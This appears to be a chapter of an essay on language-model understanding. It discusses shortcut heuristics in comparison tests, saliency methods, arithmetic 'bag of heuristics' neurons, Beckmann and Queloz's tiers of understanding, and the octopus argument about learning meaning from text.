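On coreference, every model did much worse once the answer changed. On comparison, every model except the smallest handled the familiar opposites but not the unfamiliar ones. Questions like the one about the films name two candidates, so random guessing would get about 50% right. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models learned particular words and not the general principle of comparison.

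That may be too harsh. A model that compared dates perfectly but didn't know which date an unfamiliar word referred to would also have to guess. The models had probably seen these words in their earlier training on running text, but not in questions of this kind. The result therefore shows that the skill was tied to a small vocabulary, but it doesn't rule out that the models were comparing dates.

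BERT-small seems to have followed a much simpler rule. It got 87% of the original questions exactly right when they contained "earlier", "first" or "older", and only 28% of the rest. All three words ask for the earlier date, so a model that always chose the earlier date would get 100% and 0%. These words are 2.1 times as common in the training questions as all the other comparing words together, which is a share of about 68%. If the test questions have the same mix, replacing every word with its opposite should give BERT-small a score of about

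$$0.68\times28+0.32\times87\approx47.$$

It scored 45.3, so a strong preference for the earlier date accounts for nearly the whole drop.

### Which words mattered to the model

To check whether the models relied on relevant information, Ray Choudhury and colleagues calculated saliency scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. One method, occlusion, hides a word and measures how much the model's score for its answer changes. The other, integrated gradients, adds up the answer's sensitivity to a word as the input changes gradually from blanks to the real text. In the comparison questions, the answer ought to depend on the comparing word, such as "earlier".

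They then counted how often the two kinds of evidence agreed. Agreement required the model to answer both the original and altered questions correctly, and the expected words to have significantly higher saliency than the words that should not matter.

The two methods led to opposite conclusions. On comparison, agreement measured by occlusion was 16% for BERT-small and 67% for RoBERTa-large, while agreement measured by integrated gradients was 86% and 34%. The percentages must be shares of the pairs that a model answered correctly, because BERT-small could not otherwise reach 86% on comparison. The two methods also gave opposite results on coreference, but those results rest on few examples. BERT-small's coreference figures of 83.3% and 33.3% would fit a sample of only six pairs.

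Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may not reflect how the models work. Alternatively, the small model may really have relied on the comparing words and done worse as a result. Either way, a high saliency score shows at most that a word mattered, not how the model used it. For example, a model that has learned to choose the earlier film whenever it sees "earlier" could give that word great weight, yet make no comparison when the question says "later".

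Failing the test also doesn't show what a model does instead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote a program that picks the sentence most similar to the question and answers with a name of the right type from that sentence. Its best F1 score on the coreference data was 21.5, while BERT-small scored 50.9. Even the weakest model must have used a better rule than this, or several rules.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, propose to change what the model represents internally and observe its answers. When a model completes "orangutans are ___", altering its representation of the relation "is a kind of" should change the answer, but altering its representation of the plural should not. They define competence as

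$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[S\big(M(x\mid do(z)),\,G(x\mid do(z))\big)\big].$$

Here $z$ stands for the properties that the researcher imposes, $M$ gives the model's answer, $G$ gives the answer according to a causal diagram of the task, and $S$ measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1. $S$ thus puts a number on the condition about relevant information. The diagram is easy to draw for the relation "is a kind of" but very hard to draw for an opinion about a film. The researcher also has to change one property inside the network without changing the others.

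### How people read

Ray Choudhury and colleagues judge models by what competent speakers do, but those speakers also take shortcuts. Psychologists describe much ordinary reading as "good enough": readers form an interpretation that serves their purpose and don't always check it against the grammar. In experiments by Kiel Christianson, Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues, people read sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed". Many correctly said that the baby spat up, but also said that Anna had dressed the baby, when grammatically she dressed herself. Ferreira also found that people who hear an implausible passive, such as "The dog was bitten by the man", sometimes name the dog as the biter.

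These errors resemble BERT's trouble with passives in HANS, although the people probably relied on what usually happens and BERT on words shared between the sentences. If using a heuristic ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand their own language. Schwartz and Stanovsky's defence of default meanings also suggests that using a heuristic is compatible with understanding.

The ability to correct a first interpretation distinguishes a competent reader. Someone who misreads "the dog was bitten by the man" will usually get it right on a second look. A second look would not help the "good" spotter from the kettle example. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that people rely heavily on shortcuts but can override them.

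Linguists distinguish competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. In a chapter on the cognition of language models in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. They warn against seeing human traits in a model's output too readily, and against dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way. Comparisons are often uneven because human participants get instructions and practice questions while models get neither.

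A fair test would therefore give both people and models a chance to check their answers. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of rereading is reasoning step by step before it answers. The Shortcut Suite results showed that this often helps but can also make answers worse, so it may not work for a model the way rereading works for a person.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Researchers can also look for evidence of understanding inside a model. Arithmetic suits this because the intended method is known and answers are easy to check. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step.

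They first used a technique called activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter. While the model worked on "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifted a lot, the component was important. The important components formed a circuit. When the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance on problems that the full model had answered correctly.

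In the later half of Llama's layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each of the four operations. With 16 such layers, this makes 3,200 neurons per operation. Roughly speaking, the score of a possible answer $r$ to a problem $x$ is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_n a_n(x)\,w_n(r).$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the problem, and $w_n(r)$ is how much it promotes the answer. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even.

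A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, so it gets the highest total score, although no single neuron has calculated $226-68$.

Nikankin and colleagues classed 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation as heuristics of this sort. A neuron counted if the problems that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with those that a rule covers (the threshold was 60%). They then ran two tests of whether the neurons cause the right answers:

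- They disabled all the neurons of one type and tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy on the relevant problems fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, which was more than on the others.
- For each problem, they worked out which rules should apply and disabled neurons belonging to those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

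The problem-by-problem test is more convincing because it shows that the researchers could use a problem's numbers alone to predict which neurons it depended on. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public training snapshots, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

They also compared 50 problems that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The model failed because its rules for these problems were unreliable or too weak, not because it had none.

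Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or plain memorisation. They use "heuristic" differently from Elangovan and colleagues. A heuristic in Elangovan and colleagues' sense, such as the rule that "good" means praise, gives a complete answer that is sometimes wrong, whereas one in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, such as the rule that $226-68$ lies between 150 and 180, is true but incomplete. Long addition also consists of partial rules, a table of digit sums and a rule for carrying, yet people don't usually call it a heuristic. So the models' whole method may not be a heuristic even if each part is.

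The advantage of long addition over the bag of heuristics is that the same few rules work for numbers of any length. Llama's rules cover numbers up to 1,000, which the model processes as single tokens, and they sometimes give wrong answers even in that range. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes digits separately might work differently. A model that writes out its steps could also use long addition, even if its one-step answers come from narrow rules.

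### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models and give evidence for each:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different ways of presenting the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic.
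- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts. Othello-GPT, a small model, learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position on the board from its internal activity. When they changed this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal in the changed position.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The main example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. Since $55+71=126$, the answer is $126-113=13$.

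The addition network at first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what it had learned. It treats the numbers as angles on a circle and gives each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ a score that amounts to

$$\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113},$$

with five different values of $k$. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. With $k=1$ alone, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, so the network could hardly tell them apart. With larger values of $k$, neighbours score lower but some distant numbers score high. Adding the five terms leaves only the correct answer with a high score throughout.

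This makes modular addition less different from the bag of heuristics than it seems. Both reach the answer by adding up signals that would be unreliable individually, yet Beckmann and Queloz count modular addition as principled understanding. I think they are right, because the five terms follow from one formula that covers every pair of numbers. No one has found a common formula for Llama's rules, and the rules don't cover every case.

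The tiers don't correspond to the three-way distinction. A pattern that responded to every way of praising a kettle, including "I would buy this again", would count as conceptual understanding and be a clear advance on looking for the word "good". But it wouldn't ensure that the model interprets "not" correctly, which Elangovan and colleagues' ideal requires.

### Understanding alongside shortcuts

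Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the higher tiers don't replace simpler mechanisms. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" in which memorised text, shallow rules and general circuits work in parallel. In one line of research, a circuit handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content overrode that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible, such as "All apples are vegetations". Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

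Work by Rizwan and colleagues on word overlap provides further evidence of such a mix. They found that the exact words were hardest to recover about halfway through the network, but representations of meaning were also poor there, and shared words caused the most confusions. Meaning became clearer only in later layers. This process is less orderly than the gradual, layer-by-layer shift from wording to meaning that one might expect.

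These confusions affect tools that depend on such representations. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing internal representations of words. For 64% of documents, a text that reused the wording but was not a summary scored at least as high as the real summary. The same happened for 20% of documents with BARTScore, which relies on the probability a model assigns to the text.

Shared wording also matters when researchers edit a fact stored in a model. Rizwan and colleagues tested questions unrelated to the edited fact. The model's top prediction changed for 57% of the questions worded similarly to the edit and 49% of the others. Similar wording clearly has an effect, but most of the unwanted changes would have happened without it.

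Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success on a wide range of tasks can't show whether a model relies on general principles or on many shallow rules. They think this makes models less trustworthy than people, who try to explain many things by few principles. That describes science at its best, but it is a less accurate description of somebody who hears that the dog was bitten by the man and pictures the dog biting the man. It matters more whether the general mechanism prevails when it conflicts with a shortcut, which researchers can test in both people and models.

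### Can text alone teach meaning?

Some researchers believe that a model that has learned only from text cannot understand language, whatever mechanisms it contains. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the best-known argument for this view, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller put forward in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other person asks for help fending off a bear, it can't give any, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

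The octopus argument is weak as a prediction about behaviour, because models are trained on a great deal of advice about bears. Its stronger version is that text shows which words occur together but not how those words relate to the world. More text provides more of the same kind of evidence, so even perfect advice about bears would not show that the octopus knew what a bear was.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe three replies. One, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number or justice, and people learn the meanings of such words mostly from other words. This reply is strongest for abstract and logical words and weaker for words like "red".

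Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker doesn't need personal contact with a thing to refer to it. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and a model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to it too. A sceptic can answer that a speaker must at least intend to use the name as others do, and that whether a model intends anything is also disputed.

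Ellie Pavlick considers the question empirical. If contact with the world is supposed to give concepts a certain structure, researchers can check whether a model's representations have that structure, and some do. In models trained only on text, the arrangement of colour words resembles the arrangement of colours in human perception. After a few examples of directions in a grid described in text, GPT-3 could use direction words it had not been shown. This also worked when the experimenters rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled the words. These findings show that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. They don't refute the view that meaning requires contact with the things themselves, however similar the structure.

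In a 2022 survey, about half of NLP researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The octopus argument's premise fits current systems less well, because many models now process images, and some act on computers, where they can delete a file and then detect that it is gone. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and they know of no test of whether it changes the model's representations.

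Most of the tests in the earlier chapters don't depend on this dispute. Whether "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor" is a matter of grammar, and both sides can agree on whether a model gets it right by using the grammar or by matching words. They disagree about whether success would count as understanding.

### When do enough rules become understanding?

If a model had enough rules to respond correctly to everything a competent reader can interpret, one could say it lacked nothing needed for understanding. One could also insist that understanding requires a general method, and that even a complete collection of narrow rules would only imitate understanding. On either view, the model responds correctly in every case the rules cover, so a tester trying to tell narrow rules from a general method needs cases for which nobody could have supplied a rule in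 advance.

A new word is a simple way to create cases that rules about particular words don't cover. Suppose a prompt explains that "blick" means "pleasant to use", and then asks what opinion is expressed by "a blick kettle", "hardly a blick kettle" and "It would be blick if it didn't leak". A model with separate rules for "not good" and "hardly good" has no rule for "hardly blick". If the model interprets "blick" correctly in every construction where it can interpret "good", its handling of those constructions can't depend on particular adjectives.

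Linguists call a set of rules a grammar if the rules apply to any word in a construction and work together in longer sentences. A model that had such rules and the meanings of the words would satisfy Elangovan and colleagues' definition of understanding for this task, even though a critic could say that it merely has a rule for each construction. On that view, whether rules amount to understanding depends less on how many there are than on whether they are general and combine correctly.

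Other observations can also help. The table gives what we would expect in clear cases.

| Observation | Separate narrow rules | A general method |
|---|---|---|
| A new word defined in the prompt | Fails where the rules mention particular words | Works in every construction the model already handles |
| Where errors occur | Where rules are missing or conflict | Mainly where there are many steps or facts to keep track of |
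| Disabling one component | Mostly harms the cases its rule covers | Harms most cases |
| Unusual but valid situations | Often fails | Works about as well as in usual ones |

Nikankin and colleagues' results fit the column for narrow rules, because disabling one type of neuron mainly affected the problems its rule covered. The models' results in the car-wash distance sweeps fell between the two columns.

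Van Duijn and colleagues describe an example of the last row. A model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. In the same study, an Othello model trained on randomly generated games, which cover far more of the possible positions, passed tests for a coherent picture of the game, but one trained on championship games did not. Whether a model forms a coherent picture can therefore depend on its training data, and a large language model's picture is probably coherent in some subjects and piecemeal in others.

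Van Duijn and colleagues rank evidence by whether it concerns a model's behaviour, the information it represents, or how it uses that information to produce an answer. They consider the last kind the strongest, but it is scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's internals, which limits such research mostly to small models and narrow tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, whose team studies the inner workings of models, describes a turn to a "more pragmatic vision" of this research, with testable tasks that address safety problems in today's models. Even a partial account of a model's mechanisms can answer a narrow question, such as whether the model's output for "not a good kettle" depends on its representation of "not".
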